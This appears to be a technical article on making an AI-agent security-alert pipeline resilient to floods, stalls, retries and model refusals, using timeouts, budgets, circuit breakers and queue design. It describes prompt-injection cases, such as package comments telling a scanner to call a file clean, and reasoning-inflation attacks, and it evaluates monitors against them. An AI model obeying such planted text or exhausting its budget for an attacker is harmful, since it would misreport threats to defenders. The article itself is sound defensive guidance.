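A small choice in the workflow can cause the first outcome. Elastic's workflow would keep the alert open after a refusal, because only a confident false-positive verdict closes it early. A workflow that closes every alert unless the agent reports a threat would treat the refusal as a clean result. The two designs behave the same as long as the agent answers.

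The second outcome ties up workers even though each refusal is quick. If each attempt takes ten seconds, one worker makes 360 useless calls an hour. If ten developers install the same package, their alerts could occupy all ten workers in the example pipeline. A limit on retries would free the workers, but the alerts would still need verdicts.

In the third outcome, the attacker's trick helps the SOC. Ordinary software rarely contains instructions to a malware scanner, so finding them is a good reason to raise the alert's priority. Cohen recommends treating the attempt itself as a warning sign. Some cases are harmless, such as a package of test questions for AI safety research.

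A refusal alone is much weaker evidence of planted text. If a model refuses a third of legitimate malware-analysis requests, as the 2024 models did, most refusals will probably have nothing to do with planted text. A rule that sends every refusal to an analyst as urgent would also give attackers an easy way to flood the analysts' queue. The SOC can avoid much of this by having ordinary software look for planted text first.

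### Removing and isolating the text

According to Anthropic, resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal. Before retrying, the pipeline has to remove or reword the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation. Clearing it is simpler but discards the agent's findings unless the pipeline has saved them elsewhere. The cause is often the most recent tool result, because the earlier calls succeeded. The pipeline can replace that result with a short note and keep the original file as evidence.

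The agent can then continue, but it has not examined the file. It may find nothing wrong in the remaining evidence and report a real threat as a false positive. The pipeline should therefore keep the alert marked as incomplete until another tool, another model or a person has checked the file. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, describes a gateway that detects refusals and automatically sends the refused requests to a model the SOC controls. The SOC then has to maintain two models and make sure they interpret requests in the same way. The second model also receives the planted text, including any instruction to call the file clean.

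Isolating untrusted content can limit the damage before a refusal occurs. Cohen suggests putting the file in a clearly marked block and telling the model to treat everything inside as material to analyse. This may help against text written to look like instructions, but it is less useful against a separate classifier, which checks the whole input and can react to a forbidden subject anywhere in it.

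A stronger form of isolation is to examine each file in its own model call, with no shared history. The main agent receives only a short result in a fixed format, such as a list of the file's functions or a note that the model refused. If one file in a package of 20 triggers a refusal, the other 19 still get examined. Olejnik recommends the same separation for batches, so that one refusal can't suppress the rest of the batch.

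Ordinary software can also remove the comments from program code before the model reads it. That would have removed the planted text from the Hades packages without changing what the malware did. The SOC should keep the original file because the comment is evidence. Attackers can respond by moving the text into parts of the program that the computer uses.

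## How should time limits, budgets and retries be set?

An agent that refuses a case frees its worker within seconds, but one that loops, waits or reasons at length holds its worker until something stops it, which a time limit can do. In the ten-worker example, ten 20-minute cases an hour used up the 200 spare worker-minutes. If the pipeline stops every case after 3 minutes, an attacker needs about 67 cases an hour to use up the same spare time (200 ÷ 3). To occupy all ten workers full-time, the attacker needs 200 cases an hour instead of 30.

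Lowering the time limit to 3 minutes makes the attack easier to notice, but it also cuts off real investigations that need longer. A time limit alone is not enough, because an agent can use up a token quota or overload a log server well within it.

### Timeouts, deadlines and cancellation

A timeout is the longest the pipeline will wait for one call, such as a log search or a request to a model. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends setting a timeout on every call to another service.

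A timeout on each call doesn't stop a loop of fast calls. An agent that keeps running two-second searches will never reach a 30-second timeout. Even with a limit on the number of calls, a run can still be very long. In the tests for *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), one agent could run up to 120 commands of up to 120 seconds each, or four hours in total, so the researchers also stopped each run after 40 minutes.

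That overall limit is a deadline, and each step of the investigation should get only the time left before it. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a server that allows 30 seconds for a request and works on it for 7 seconds before calling a second server. The second server then gets 23 seconds, and passes on whatever remains when it calls a third.

Suppose an investigation has 3 minutes and triage takes 40 seconds, which leaves 140 seconds for the specialised agents. If one of them works for 50 seconds and then starts a log search, the search can have at most 90 seconds, even if its usual timeout is 2 minutes. If each step started its own 3-minute clock, five steps in a row could take 15 minutes. In a SOC, the clock should normally start when a worker picks up the alert, because an alert that has waited in a queue still needs a proper investigation.

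When a time limit expires, the worker stops waiting, but the log server may keep searching. If it does and the agent tries again, the server has two searches to run. Google recommends passing the cancellation on to every service working on the request. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one way to do this on a single computer. Its agent, OpenDev, starts each command in a group with any programs the command launches, so that it can end them all together.

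A SOC should measure when each worker becomes free, because a worker can stay occupied well past the time limit, as happened in Yu and colleagues' log-summarising test. If a 3-minute limit had the same 5-minute overrun, each stalled case would occupy a worker for 8 minutes. It would then take only 25 stalled cases an hour to fill the spare capacity, compared with 67 if there were no overrun.

### Ceilings on tokens, steps and tool calls

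A budget can also limit what an investigation consumes. Shen and colleagues name enforced quotas as one of the remedies for tools that trap agents in loops. Each kind of limit leaves a different gap:

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout on each call | A search that never returns | A loop of fast calls |
| Deadline for the investigation | Any case that holds a worker too long | Heavy use of tokens or tools within the time allowed |
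| Token ceiling | Reasoning inflation | An agent waiting for a tool that has hung |
| Step ceiling | An agent that keeps finding one more thing to check | One step whose code sends hundreds of requests |
| Tool-call ceiling | Repeated searches and status checks | Long reasoning between calls |

Agents reach some limits far more often than others. *CodeClash* (2025), a contest between coding agents, allowed each agent 30 turns and $1 of model use per round. Some models often ran out of turns, but almost none reached the cost limit. A limit that agents seldom reach can still be useful if it does not affect normal runs and stops a rare, expensive one.

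Long runs also cost more per step, because each model call includes the whole conversation so far. *TurnCost* (2026) analysed coding runs and found that cost grew roughly as the number of turns to the power 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. Setting a step limit twice as high as necessary therefore more than doubles the worst-case bill.

As Elastic's forensic agent showed, a cap written only in the agent's instructions may not hold, so the software around the agent has to enforce it. Telling the agent how much of its budget it has used still helps. In the study with the 120-command limit, each result included a running count of commands used, because without it agents tended to use all their commands exploring and submit nothing.

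Most agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, already include step limits. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the limit is max_turns, and a run that exceeds it raises a MaxTurnsExceeded error. The pipeline has to catch and record this error, or the alert will have no verdict. LangGraph's equivalent is the "recursion limit".

Developers can omit these settings or apply them in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* reports 74 potential endless loops, of which manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The most common type, with 17 cases, was a retry loop without a limit. For example, when the model in an assistant published by NVIDIA returned an empty reply, the program asked it for "a real output", and could repeat this forever.

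A limit on an inner loop doesn't limit the loop around it. Suppose a reviewing program sends an agent's report back until it passes a check. With max_turns set to 10, each run ends after ten turns, but nothing limits the number of runs. Twenty rejected reports would use up to 200 turns without exceeding the limit on any run. The pipeline also needs a limit on the number of reviews, or one budget for the whole investigation.

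### Choosing a limit from measured run times

Amazon's engineers choose a timeout by first deciding what share of healthy calls they are willing to cut off. If they accept one in 1,000, they set the timeout at the 99.9th percentile, the time within which 99.9 per cent of measured calls finish. If nearly all calls take about the same time, they add a margin, because a slight slowdown could otherwise push most calls over the limit at once.

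Setting a time limit at a high percentile of normal running times works well for log searches and other short calls, where a retry can usually repair a false timeout. It works less well for whole investigations, which vary much more in length. Suppose a SOC receives 400 alerts an hour and 98 per cent of its normal investigations finish within 3 minutes. A 3-minute limit would cut off eight investigations an hour, or 192 a day. If those were the intrusions that involved several servers, the SOC would lose its most important investigations. Before choosing a limit, it should read a sample of the cases that the limit would have stopped. It should also exclude from its measurements any periods when it may have been under attack, since stalled cases would raise the percentiles.

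Setting the limit very high is also dangerous. Google describes a service with 1,000 worker slots that normally handles 1,000 requests a second, each taking a tenth of a second. A fault then prevents 5 per cent of the requests from ever finishing. With a 100-second limit, 1,000 times the normal duration, the stuck requests alone would need 5,000 slots (50 a second × 100 seconds). The service could handle only about 20 per cent of all requests, although the fault affects only 5 per cent.

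Tight turn limits saved money in two studies of coding agents, but their effect on the share of tasks solved varied. Gao and Peng (2026), in *More with Less*, set the maximum number of turns at the 75th percentile of unrestricted runs. This cut costs by 24 to 68 per cent, and the agents solved nearly as many tasks. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, applied the same cap to recorded runs of another model, Qwen3.6-27B. It saved only 13 to 21 per cent of the cost, and the share of tasks solved fell by 8 to 16 percentage points.

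Much of that loss came from discarding unfinished work. When Yang and colleagues submitted whatever code the agent had written when it reached the cap, the loss was at most 4.3 points. A SOC agent can get a similar benefit by saving its evidence and current assessment after each step, though the pipeline has to treat that assessment as provisional.

Extra time often brings little benefit. When *Codoku* (2026), a test built from programming puzzles, doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's limits on time, cost and requests, the model solved only eight more of 54 cases. In a SOC, that gain could easily justify the cost if the extra cases were real intrusions, but not if they were junk emails.

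It therefore makes sense to set separate limits for different types of alert. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, notes that a fixed limit does little harm when the work has a natural maximum, and much more when nobody can tell how hard the next legitimate question will be. A fixed limit is better suited to checking a reported email against known phishing campaigns than to tracing everything an intruder touched, which has no natural maximum.

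A pipeline can also start with a low limit and extend it when a case needs more time. Gao and Peng found that extensions on demand saved a further 12 to 24 per cent compared with a fixed limit. But if the agent can get an extension just by asking, an attacker could plant text that convinces it that it has more to do. According to the survey, it is not yet established how well such flexible budgets withstand reasoning-inflation attacks. A safer rule would grant one extension, with its own ceiling, and only if ordinary software finds that recent searches have produced new evidence.

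### Stopping work that makes no progress

Even with a well-chosen time limit, a stuck agent can keep running until the limit expires. A progress check can stop it earlier, and the simplest kind looks for repeated tool calls. OpenDev compares each tool call with the previous 20 and intervenes when the same call, with the same inputs, has appeared three times.

*RADAgent* (2026), which automates a type of genetic analysis, has a similar check that tells the agent to stop and summarise its results. The check intervened 14 times in the recorded runs and ended the loop 12 times. In the other two cases, the agent continued until it reached its maximum number of calls. The sample is small, but those two cases show why a progress check can't replace a hard limit.

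An agent can also pass this check by accident if it changes one word in each search. A better check is whether the last five calls have added any new address, file or event to the case. If they haven't, the agent is probably making no progress, even if its searches vary. Tools that normally need several status requests before they finish should be exempt from this check and have their own limits.

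The check has to run outside the agent, because agents are poor judges of when to stop. Yang and colleagues studied coding agents that often kept working after their code had passed their own tests. At the first passing test, the researchers asked the agent whether it wanted to submit, and it said yes in only 6 to 7 per cent of 439 cases. When it chose to continue, the code already passed tests that the agent could not see 61 to 72 per cent of the time.

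A second copy of the model, acting as a judge, did better but saved less than a simple rule that stopped the agent once the same code had passed its tests twice. The rule cut costs by 20.8 per cent and the judge by 14.0 per cent, and each reduced the share of tasks solved by about half a percentage point. With different software around the same model, the rule cut costs by 54.2 per cent but reduced the share of tasks solved by 2.8 points, because the agent's later work more often repaired a mistake in that setup. A SOC would therefore have to test such a rule on its own agent. A SOC also has no direct equivalent of a passing test. The nearest might be a verdict that stays the same while two further searches find nothing new, but nobody appears to have tested this.

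None of these agents was under attack, and planted text would probably worsen their judgement. How long an agent keeps working unnecessarily also depends on the model. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), four models typically continued for 66 to 74 steps after they had enough evidence to act, while the others continued for 7 to 21.

Agents can also use past cases to decide when to stop. *EET* (2026) used experience from earlier runs to end coding tasks early. With GPT-5-mini, it cut the costs of three agents by 19 to 55 per cent, and none of them solved fewer tasks. SOCs have plenty of past cases to learn from, but a rule based on ordinary cases might end an investigation too soon when the attack is of a new kind.

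### Defences tested against reasoning inflation

Li and colleagues tested two defences against their own attack, OTora, on the shopping agent with the Llama model. A relevance filter discarded web content that seemed unrelated to the task. A runtime monitor ended the run if any turn used far more reasoning tokens than normal. The limit was set in standard deviations, which measure how much normal turns vary.

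| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 95% correct, all completed |
| Relevance filter, medium | 68% | 81% correct |
| Relevance filter, strictest | 22% | 41% correct |
| Runtime monitor, limit 2 standard deviations above average | 70% | 84% completed |
| Runtime monitor, limit 1 standard deviation above average | 38% | 55% completed |

Neither defence is usable at its strictest setting. The filter performed poorly because the attack text was written to look relevant to the task. The monitor missed many attacks because they spread the extra reasoning over several turns. Even at the monitor's strictest setting, the attacks that succeeded still increased reasoning 8.5-fold.

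The monitor judged each turn separately, so a deadline for the whole run would have been harder to evade. A typical attacked run took 325 seconds, so a 3-minute deadline would have stopped it. Li and colleagues discuss such budgets but did not test them. They warn that a strict budget cuts off legitimate long tasks, while a generous one still allows slow, persistent attacks.

Slow attacks would remain a problem for the ten-worker pipeline. With a 3-minute limit, an attacker could send 100 cases an hour that each take 2 minutes, which would use all 200 spare worker-minutes without any case reaching the limit. That is only about 50% more than the 67 cases needed if each ran for the full 3 minutes. A SOC can look for such an attack by tracking the average time spent on each type of alert, even if no single case stands out.

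A more sophisticated monitor uses a second model to read the first model's reasoning as it appears. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested one that interrupts the model when it starts to loop or drift from its task. One attack kept a small reasoning model running for more than 428 seconds, and the monitor cut this to less than 4. In a separate test on 193 correct pieces of reasoning, the monitor raised two false alarms (1.04 per cent).

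These results are encouraging but only partly relevant to a SOC. The false-alarm test and the attack test used different monitoring models. The interrupted model wrote only about a ninth of its normal output, so it had probably not answered the question. In a SOC, the monitor would free the worker by stopping a slow investigation, but the alert would remain unresolved.

The monitor can also add to the delay. It waited for a blank line before checking each step, but one looping model never wrote a blank line. The monitor then had to process the whole loop at once, which raised the total time from 42 to 50 seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest checking after a fixed amount of text instead. A monitor that uses the same model service as the agents would also use up some of the agents' quota.

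### How retries multiply

Pipelines need some retries because model services fail fairly often. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by Datadog, a monitoring company, in which 5 per cent of calls to language models returned errors. At that rate, an agent that makes four model calls has a 19 per cent chance of at least one error. If errors were independent, retrying each failed call once would reduce the chance that any call still fails to about 1 per cent. Errors during an outage are not independent, so retries then add load without helping much.

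Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry a failure. Suppose the workflow runs a failed agent up to three times, the agent tries a failed search three times, and the search tool sends each request three times. One alert can then cause 27 requests (3 × 3 × 3). If each request takes 30 seconds to time out, together they occupy the worker for more than 13 minutes. Five such layers would cause 243 requests. The Amazon Builders' Library therefore recommends retrying at only one layer.

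Retries can also turn a slight overload into a serious one. In an example from Google, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which return a second later on top of the next 10,100. It then rejects 200, then 300, and so on. Several measures limit this effect:

- **Backoff** makes the client wait longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, up to a maximum.
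- **Jitter** adds a random delay. Without it, ten workers that failed together would all try again at the same moment.
- **A retry budget** limits retries across the whole pipeline. Google suggests, for example, 60 a minute for each running program, after which failed requests are not retried.

If the ten-worker pipeline makes 1,600 model calls an hour and 5 per cent fail, it normally needs about 80 retries an hour. A budget of 160 retries an hour would cover twice that number and limit the extra load in an outage to 10 per cent. A worker waiting to retry is still occupied, so the waiting time also has to count towards the investigation's deadline.

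Retrying can't fix some errors, such as a missing file or a command that always fails. *ChromaFlow* (2026) found that retrying these used up an agent's budget without giving it any new evidence. Failed attempts left in the conversation can also make the next attempt worse. In the mathematical model in *Why Retrying Fails*, clearing them before retrying reduces the number of attempts needed.

Restarting a whole investigation is usually wasteful. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested whether coding agents should continue unpromising runs or stop them early and start again. Under a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved more tasks at a lower cost in all 56 comparisons, partly because the new run seldom had enough tokens left to finish. A SOC agent that loses its connection should therefore resume from its saved findings where possible.

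Retrying a response action needs more care than retrying a search. If a request to reset a password times out, the reset may still have gone through, and a second one could lock out the employee who has just received the new password. Many services accept an idempotency key, a unique label that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found that models don't always reuse the right key. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when an irrelevant second key was described one way, but in only 10 of 40 when it was described another way. Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the right key every time.

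It is safer to have ordinary software manage the keys. If a service doesn't support them, the software can check whether the action has already happened before retrying. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), this check greatly reduced duplicate actions, and the agents still completed most of their tasks.

### Circuit breakers

Even with sensible timeouts and retries, one failed service can overload the pipeline. Suppose every investigation looks up an IP address in a reputation service that has stopped responding. Three attempts of 30 seconds each add 90 seconds to every alert. The 400 alerts an hour then need 1,000 worker-minutes, but the pipeline has only 600.

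A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service for a while and then tests whether it has recovered. It has three states:

1. **Closed:** calls go through normally, and the breaker counts failures.
2. **Open:** after too many failures, the breaker rejects every call immediately.
3. **Half-open:** after a set time, it lets one or a few test calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again.

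While the breaker is open, the pipeline continues each investigation without the lookup and records that the result is missing. Each alert takes about a minute again, so the pipeline keeps up.

Amazon's engineers prefer retry budgets to circuit breakers, because breakers give a system a second mode of operation that is hard to test and can delay recovery. A retry budget works well when a service fails quickly but helps less when it hangs. In the example, even one 30-second attempt per alert would raise the work to 600 worker-minutes an hour, the pipeline's entire capacity. The SOC would need a circuit breaker, a much shorter timeout, or a way to continue the investigation while the lookup is pending.

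An attacker might also trip a breaker on purpose. If five malformed files in a row make a malware-analysis tool return errors, a simple breaker would open and stop the analysis of every file. The breaker should count failures such as timeouts and lost connections, but not errors that the tool reports as specific to one file. A crash caused by a file is hard to distinguish from an ordinary outage, so the breaker should open only after failures from several unrelated alerts.

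## How should alerts be queued so that a flood or a stuck case does not block the rest?

Time limits keep a single case from holding a worker for long, but they barely help against a flood of short cases. None of the 2,000 phishing reports in the earlier example would take close to 3 minutes, so a 3-minute limit would not stop them. A SOC can handle a flood better by deciding, before any model call, which alerts need their own investigation and which can wait.

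### Storing each alert first

The pipeline should write every alert to durable storage, such as a database on disk, before it calls a model or any other service that might fail. An alert held only in a program's memory is lost when the program restarts, and overload makes restarts more likely. An overloaded server can run out of threads, the internal slots it uses for work, and fail its health checks, and many platforms automatically restart a program that fails them. Overload can also spread. Google describes how a server that runs short of memory caches less data, so it sends more requests to the services behind it and may overload them too.

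A worker then takes the alert on a lease, which means the store hides it from other workers for a set time. The store removes the alert only once the worker has recorded a verdict. If the worker crashes, the lease runs out and another worker can take the alert. The lease has to be longer than the investigation's deadline. With a 3-minute deadline and a 2-minute lease, a second worker would start on any case that took the first more than 2 minutes.

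### Closing alerts with fixed rules

The next step is to apply fixed rules that take little compute, such as the database queries that Elastic runs before its first agent. Elastic puts that agent's average use at about 50,000 tokens per alert, compared with 500,000 or more for a general-purpose agent. At the lower figure, 2,000 phishing reports would use 100 million tokens, so a rule that closes a quarter of them, perhaps by recognising the company's own newsletters, would save 25 million.

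An attacker who learns a rule can try to match it. A rule that closes any report about email from a known supplier would miss an attack sent from that supplier's hijacked mailbox. Matching a specific message that the company itself sent is safer than trusting everything from a familiar address.

### Grouping near-identical alerts

The remaining alerts may contain hundreds of copies of the same email. Ordinary software can compare their senders, links, attachments and wording, and group near-identical reports. The pipeline investigates one report from each group and attaches later matching reports to that one.

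The pipeline has to group alerts before a worker takes them. Elastic's workflow looks up recent cases that involve the same addresses or files, which helps its agents recognise a repeat. But each alert that needs deeper investigation still gets its own case, so the lookup doesn't reduce the number of investigations.

Suppose the software sorts the 2,000 reports into 40 groups and the pipeline investigates each group once. Those 40 investigations take 40 worker-minutes, or four minutes of the pipeline's full capacity. Spread over the hour, they raise the load from 400 to 440 investigations and the average wait from 3 to about 6 seconds. Token use for the flood falls from 100 million to 2 million.

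The attacker can respond by varying every message, which language models have made cheap. The pipeline has room for only 200 extra investigations an hour, so grouping has to eliminate 90 per cent of the flood to prevent a backlog:

| Investigations left after grouping | Backlog after one hour | Wait for a new alert | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | About 6 seconds | None |
| 500 | 300 | 30 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
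| 1,000 | 800 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| 2,000 (no grouping) | 1,800 | 3 hours | 9 hours |

Looser matching catches more of the variations, but also makes a real attack easier to hide in a large group. If one email in a group of 50 contains a malicious link and the others are junk, investigating a single email will probably miss it. A random sample of five would include it only 10 per cent of the time.

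Ordinary software can check every email in the group using far fewer resources than an agent. It can remove any email whose link, attachment, reply address or phone number differs from the one the agent examined. But an attacker can then break up the whole group by giving every email a different link.

A pipeline can use loose groups to decide the order of work and strict groups to decide which reports share a verdict. If 1,000 emails have similar wording but different links, they form one loose group, and the pipeline investigates them one at a time. Each email still gets its own verdict, but the group never occupies more than one worker.

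Identical emails can also need different responses. If 50 people receive the same phishing email and one enters a password, the verdict is the same for all 50, but that one account needs urgent attention. The pipeline should check each recipient's activity separately. It should also require stronger evidence before closing a large group, because a single mistake would close every report in it. Investigating each of the 40 groups a second time would take only another four minutes of full capacity.

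### Deciding which alerts go first

With a priority queue, a free worker takes the most urgent alert instead of the oldest. Suppose the pipeline puts all 2,000 phishing reports behind the 400 ordinary alerts. By standard queueing formulas, the ordinary alerts wait about 18 seconds on average, even at the height of the flood. The pipeline uses its remaining capacity of 200 investigations an hour for the phishing reports, and the last ones wait nine hours.

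Moving a flood of phishing reports to a lower-priority queue works well unless one of them describes the real attack. The SOC could raise an alert's priority the longer it waits, but hundreds of old phishing reports would eventually overtake new alerts. Giving the lower-priority queue a small fixed share of the workers is safer, because its reports keep moving without displacing everything else.

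Prioritising alerts also gives attackers a reason to make theirs look serious. They can send emails that mention payroll, or trigger detection rules that the SOC has labelled critical. The pipeline should base priority mainly on facts from the company's own systems, such as what an account can access, whether its owner clicked a link in the email, and whether a separate sensor also detected suspicious activity. Using a language model to set priority would require a call for every alert in the flood, and planted text could influence its answer.

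Even these facts don't fully solve the problem, because an attacker who tries wrong passwords on every administrator's account will trigger many alerts about genuinely important accounts, so the urgent queue needs grouping and limits as well.

### Limiting what one source can use

In *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, recommends limiting how many requests one source can make in a given time. In a SOC, each source might be allowed to start ten investigations immediately and one more every six minutes. Further alerts from that source would go to a slower queue.

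Deciding what counts as a source is hard. In the email bombing attack that Darktrace described, more than 150 emails came from 107 domains, or fewer than two per domain, so a limit on each domain would have had almost no effect. Attackers can also forge a real supplier's address and use up that supplier's allowance, and the SOC will then postpone genuine alerts about the supplier.

An employee's login is harder to forge, so the SOC could limit how many reports each employee can send. But an attacker who email-bombs an employee may phone them next, and if hundreds of email reports have used up the employee's allowance, an alert about malware on their laptop has to wait. The SOC can avoid this by setting a separate allowance for each combination of employee and detection rule, so that email reports don't use up the allowance for malware alerts.

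A limit on the whole category is the hardest to evade. If all phishing reports together can start at most 100 investigations an hour, the pipeline's load stays at or below 500 an hour and the average wait is about 18 seconds, no matter how many addresses the attacker uses. But 2,000 reports would then take 20 hours to process, or 24 minutes if they were first combined into 40 groups.

### Reserving workers and model quota

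Even with a priority queue, an urgent alert has to wait if every worker is stuck on a long case. A bulkhead gives each kind of work its own workers, so a flood or a stuck case in one group doesn't block the others.

Suppose the SOC reserves two of its ten workers for urgent alerts. If each investigation takes a minute, those two can complete 120 an hour, even when the other eight are stuck or busy with a flood of phishing reports. If 40 of the usual 400 alerts an hour are urgent, the urgent ones wait about 8 seconds on average.

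On a normal day, reserving the two workers raises the average wait for the other 360 alerts only from 3 to about 11 seconds, because the reserved workers sometimes sit idle while those alerts queue. A SOC may want to let the reserved workers take ordinary alerts when they are free, but then an urgent alert can arrive just after both have started long cases. With a 3-minute limit that stops work promptly, the urgent alert would wait up to 3 minutes for one of them.

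The guarantee of 120 investigations an hour also depends on how long urgent cases take, because the SOC has reserved two workers, which provide 120 minutes of worker time each hour. If each case runs to a 3-minute limit, the two workers complete only 40 an hour. If each takes 20 minutes, they complete six.

An attacker can also target the workers reserved for urgent alerts. If 300 alerts an hour look urgent, the two workers fall 180 behind in the first hour, and a new urgent alert waits an hour and a half, longer than an ordinary one. The SOC could let a limited number of urgent alerts overflow to the other workers. Without a limit, the attacker could fill the whole pipeline by making every alert look urgent.

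The two workers also need their own share of the model quota. At 50,000 tokens each, 120 investigations an hour use 6 million tokens, a quarter of the 24-million quota in the earlier example. If the provider offers only one quota for the whole account, the pipeline has to count tokens itself and stop other work from using the reserved share. An expert quoted by ReversingLabs, a software security company, warns that one request can become hundreds of operations and drain quotas that other users need. The expert recommends separate budgets for each user and session, and limits on how many operations run at once.

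The same applies to tools. *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, by Velida, describes a personal health-data assistant whose gateway allows at most 100 tool calls a minute. This limit protects the databases behind the gateway, but one runaway conversation could still use the whole allowance. Velida notes that a system with many users would need a quota for each session. For the same reason, a SOC whose log server can run 20 searches at once might reserve four for urgent cases.

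### When the queue is full

A bounded queue has a maximum length, which the SOC can calculate with Little's law. If no alert should wait more than 10 minutes and the pipeline completes 600 alerts an hour, the queue can hold 100. The example flood would fill it in just over three minutes, so a full queue is also a good early alarm.

When its queue is full, the pipeline can slow down whatever sends it work, a method called back-pressure. This suits senders that can safely wait. A program that splits one investigation into 20 log searches can hold back the last ten until the log server catches up. A detection rule that matches the same event every second could send one updated alert every five minutes.

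Back-pressure doesn't slow attackers down, and it is a poor way to treat employees who report suspicious emails. Some outside services also discard an alert if they can't deliver it after a few attempts. The pipeline should therefore keep accepting alerts into durable storage and apply back-pressure only to the steps after storage.

If slowing the senders isn't enough, the pipeline has to shed load by dropping or postponing less important work. Zhen (2025), in *Preventing Avalanche Failures in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, recommends shedding queued requests during an overload, setting retry budgets, and temporarily simplifying the service. At Baidu, the Chinese internet company where Zhen works, stuck requests can keep clogging a system after engineers have fixed the original fault.

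Dropping a request is usually reasonable for a website, because someone whose page fails to load can try again. After a minute they have probably left and no longer need the page, so some web services handle the newest requests first during an overload.

Dropping a security alert is much more dangerous than dropping a web request. The event behind the alert may never recur, so the SOC may not get a second alert. Nobody may notice that an alert is missing, whereas a person usually knows when a web request fails. An alert can also stay useful for weeks if the intruder is still in the network. A SOC should therefore postpone alerts instead of deleting them.

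The pipeline can also reduce the work on each alert, which OWASP calls graceful degradation. If a short check takes 20 seconds instead of a minute, ten workers can check 1,800 alerts an hour. The ungrouped flood then leaves a backlog of 600 instead of 1,800, and a new alert waits 20 minutes instead of three hours. The short check will miss some attacks, so the pipeline should use it to decide which alerts need a full investigation first, and record that the others have had only a short check.

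### Keeping a record of postponed alerts

Postponed alerts are as easy to overlook as skipped ones, because nothing looks wrong. Snyk's training lesson *Cascading Failures* describes an imaginary company whose agents mistakenly shut down too many servers. Requests then fail before they reach the services that would have raised alerts, so the number of alerts falls and a monitoring agent reports success. Snyk recommends raising an alarm when alert volume drops suddenly without a known reason.

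A pipeline that sheds load can create the same false impression, so each postponed alert needs a record of when it arrived, why it was postponed and when it is due to return. The number of postponed alerts should appear on the SOC's main dashboard, and the hourly comparison of alerts with verdicts has to include them. Suppose the pipeline postpones everything beyond a queue of 100 during the flood. By the end of the hour, it has received 2,400 alerts, given verdicts on 600, queued 100 and postponed 1,700. The last three numbers add up to 2,400, and a lower total would mean the pipeline had lost some alerts.

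The pipeline should work through the postponed alerts gradually as capacity becomes free. Returning all 1,700 at once would recreate the flood.

### Dead-letter queues

An alert that keeps failing, such as one with a malformed file, moves to the dead-letter queue after a few attempts. The queue should store the original alert, the error and the step that failed, so that someone can find the cause.

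If nobody checks the dead-letter queue, an attacker who knows that malformed files end up there can hide a real attack by including one. The SOC should therefore monitor the age of the oldest item as well as the number of items, because one serious alert can sit unnoticed in an otherwise empty queue.

Ordinary outages can also fill the dead-letter queue. If the log server is down for an hour, all 400 alerts from that hour may fail three times, even though nothing is wrong with them. The pipeline can avoid this by not counting attempts while a circuit breaker has stopped calls to the server. If the alerts have already moved to the dead-letter queue, the pipeline can process them in two hours with its spare capacity of 200 investigations an hour. It should return them to the main queue at about that rate, because putting all 400 at the front would delay new alerts by 40 minutes.

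### What OWASP recommends

Two entries in OWASP's lists cover parts of this design. One is Cascading Failures, the eighth risk in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025). The list describes it as false signals that spread through automated pipelines with growing effects. The entry is about how a fault spreads, whatever caused it, so it applies to both attacks and accidents.

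Velida quotes the entry's ten guidelines. The one closest to queue design recommends "quotas, progress caps, circuit breakers between planner and executor". Others recommend isolating agents, assuming that models and outside services will fail, and slowing or pausing the system when something unusual spreads quickly. None of the ten explains how to queue, group or prioritise alerts, or gives a figure for a quota or cap.

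The Unbounded Consumption entry in OWASP's separate list for language model applications is more directly relevant. The 2025 version recommends limiting the number of queued actions, setting limits per source, and degrading gracefully. But it doesn't cover what to do with an action that exceeds the limit, which is the hardest decision for a SOC.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of that list in August, and Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now focuses on attacks that cost the attacker very little and the victim a lot, and includes a warning that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough. This matches the earlier example, in which ten 20-minute cases filled the pipeline but barely changed the number of alerts.

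Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new edition recommends cost controls that count tokens, hard spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop loops and limit how many operations one request can start. A single spending cap for the whole SOC pipeline would be risky because an attacker could stop every investigation by using it up. With separate caps, a phishing flood could exhaust the budget for phishing reports while the two reserved workers continued to investigate urgent alerts.

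## What should happen to an alert when the agent cannot finish?

Even a well-run pipeline will have alerts that its agents can't finish, because a deadline expires, a model refuses to analyse the evidence or the model's provider has an outage. The pipeline needs a rule for handling these alerts. Closing them can hide an attack, while cutting the affected machines off from the network can shut down a business service.

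Engineers call this a choice between failing open and failing closed. A system that fails open lets things through when it breaks, and one that fails closed blocks them. Dismissing an unfinished alert is failing open, because whatever caused the alert can continue, while isolating the machine is failing closed.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed set of rules for automated cyber defence, describes an imaginary case in which failing closed goes wrong. An agent sees a mass renaming of files on an important application server, which is typical of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes an account that the server's software needs. The renaming turns out to be part of an approved data migration, and customers lose a service. But if ransomware had caused the renaming, closing the alert would have given the attackers time to encrypt the server.

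### Defaults for each step

A SOC can avoid much of this dilemma by choosing a separate default for each step:

| Step | Default when the agent cannot finish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
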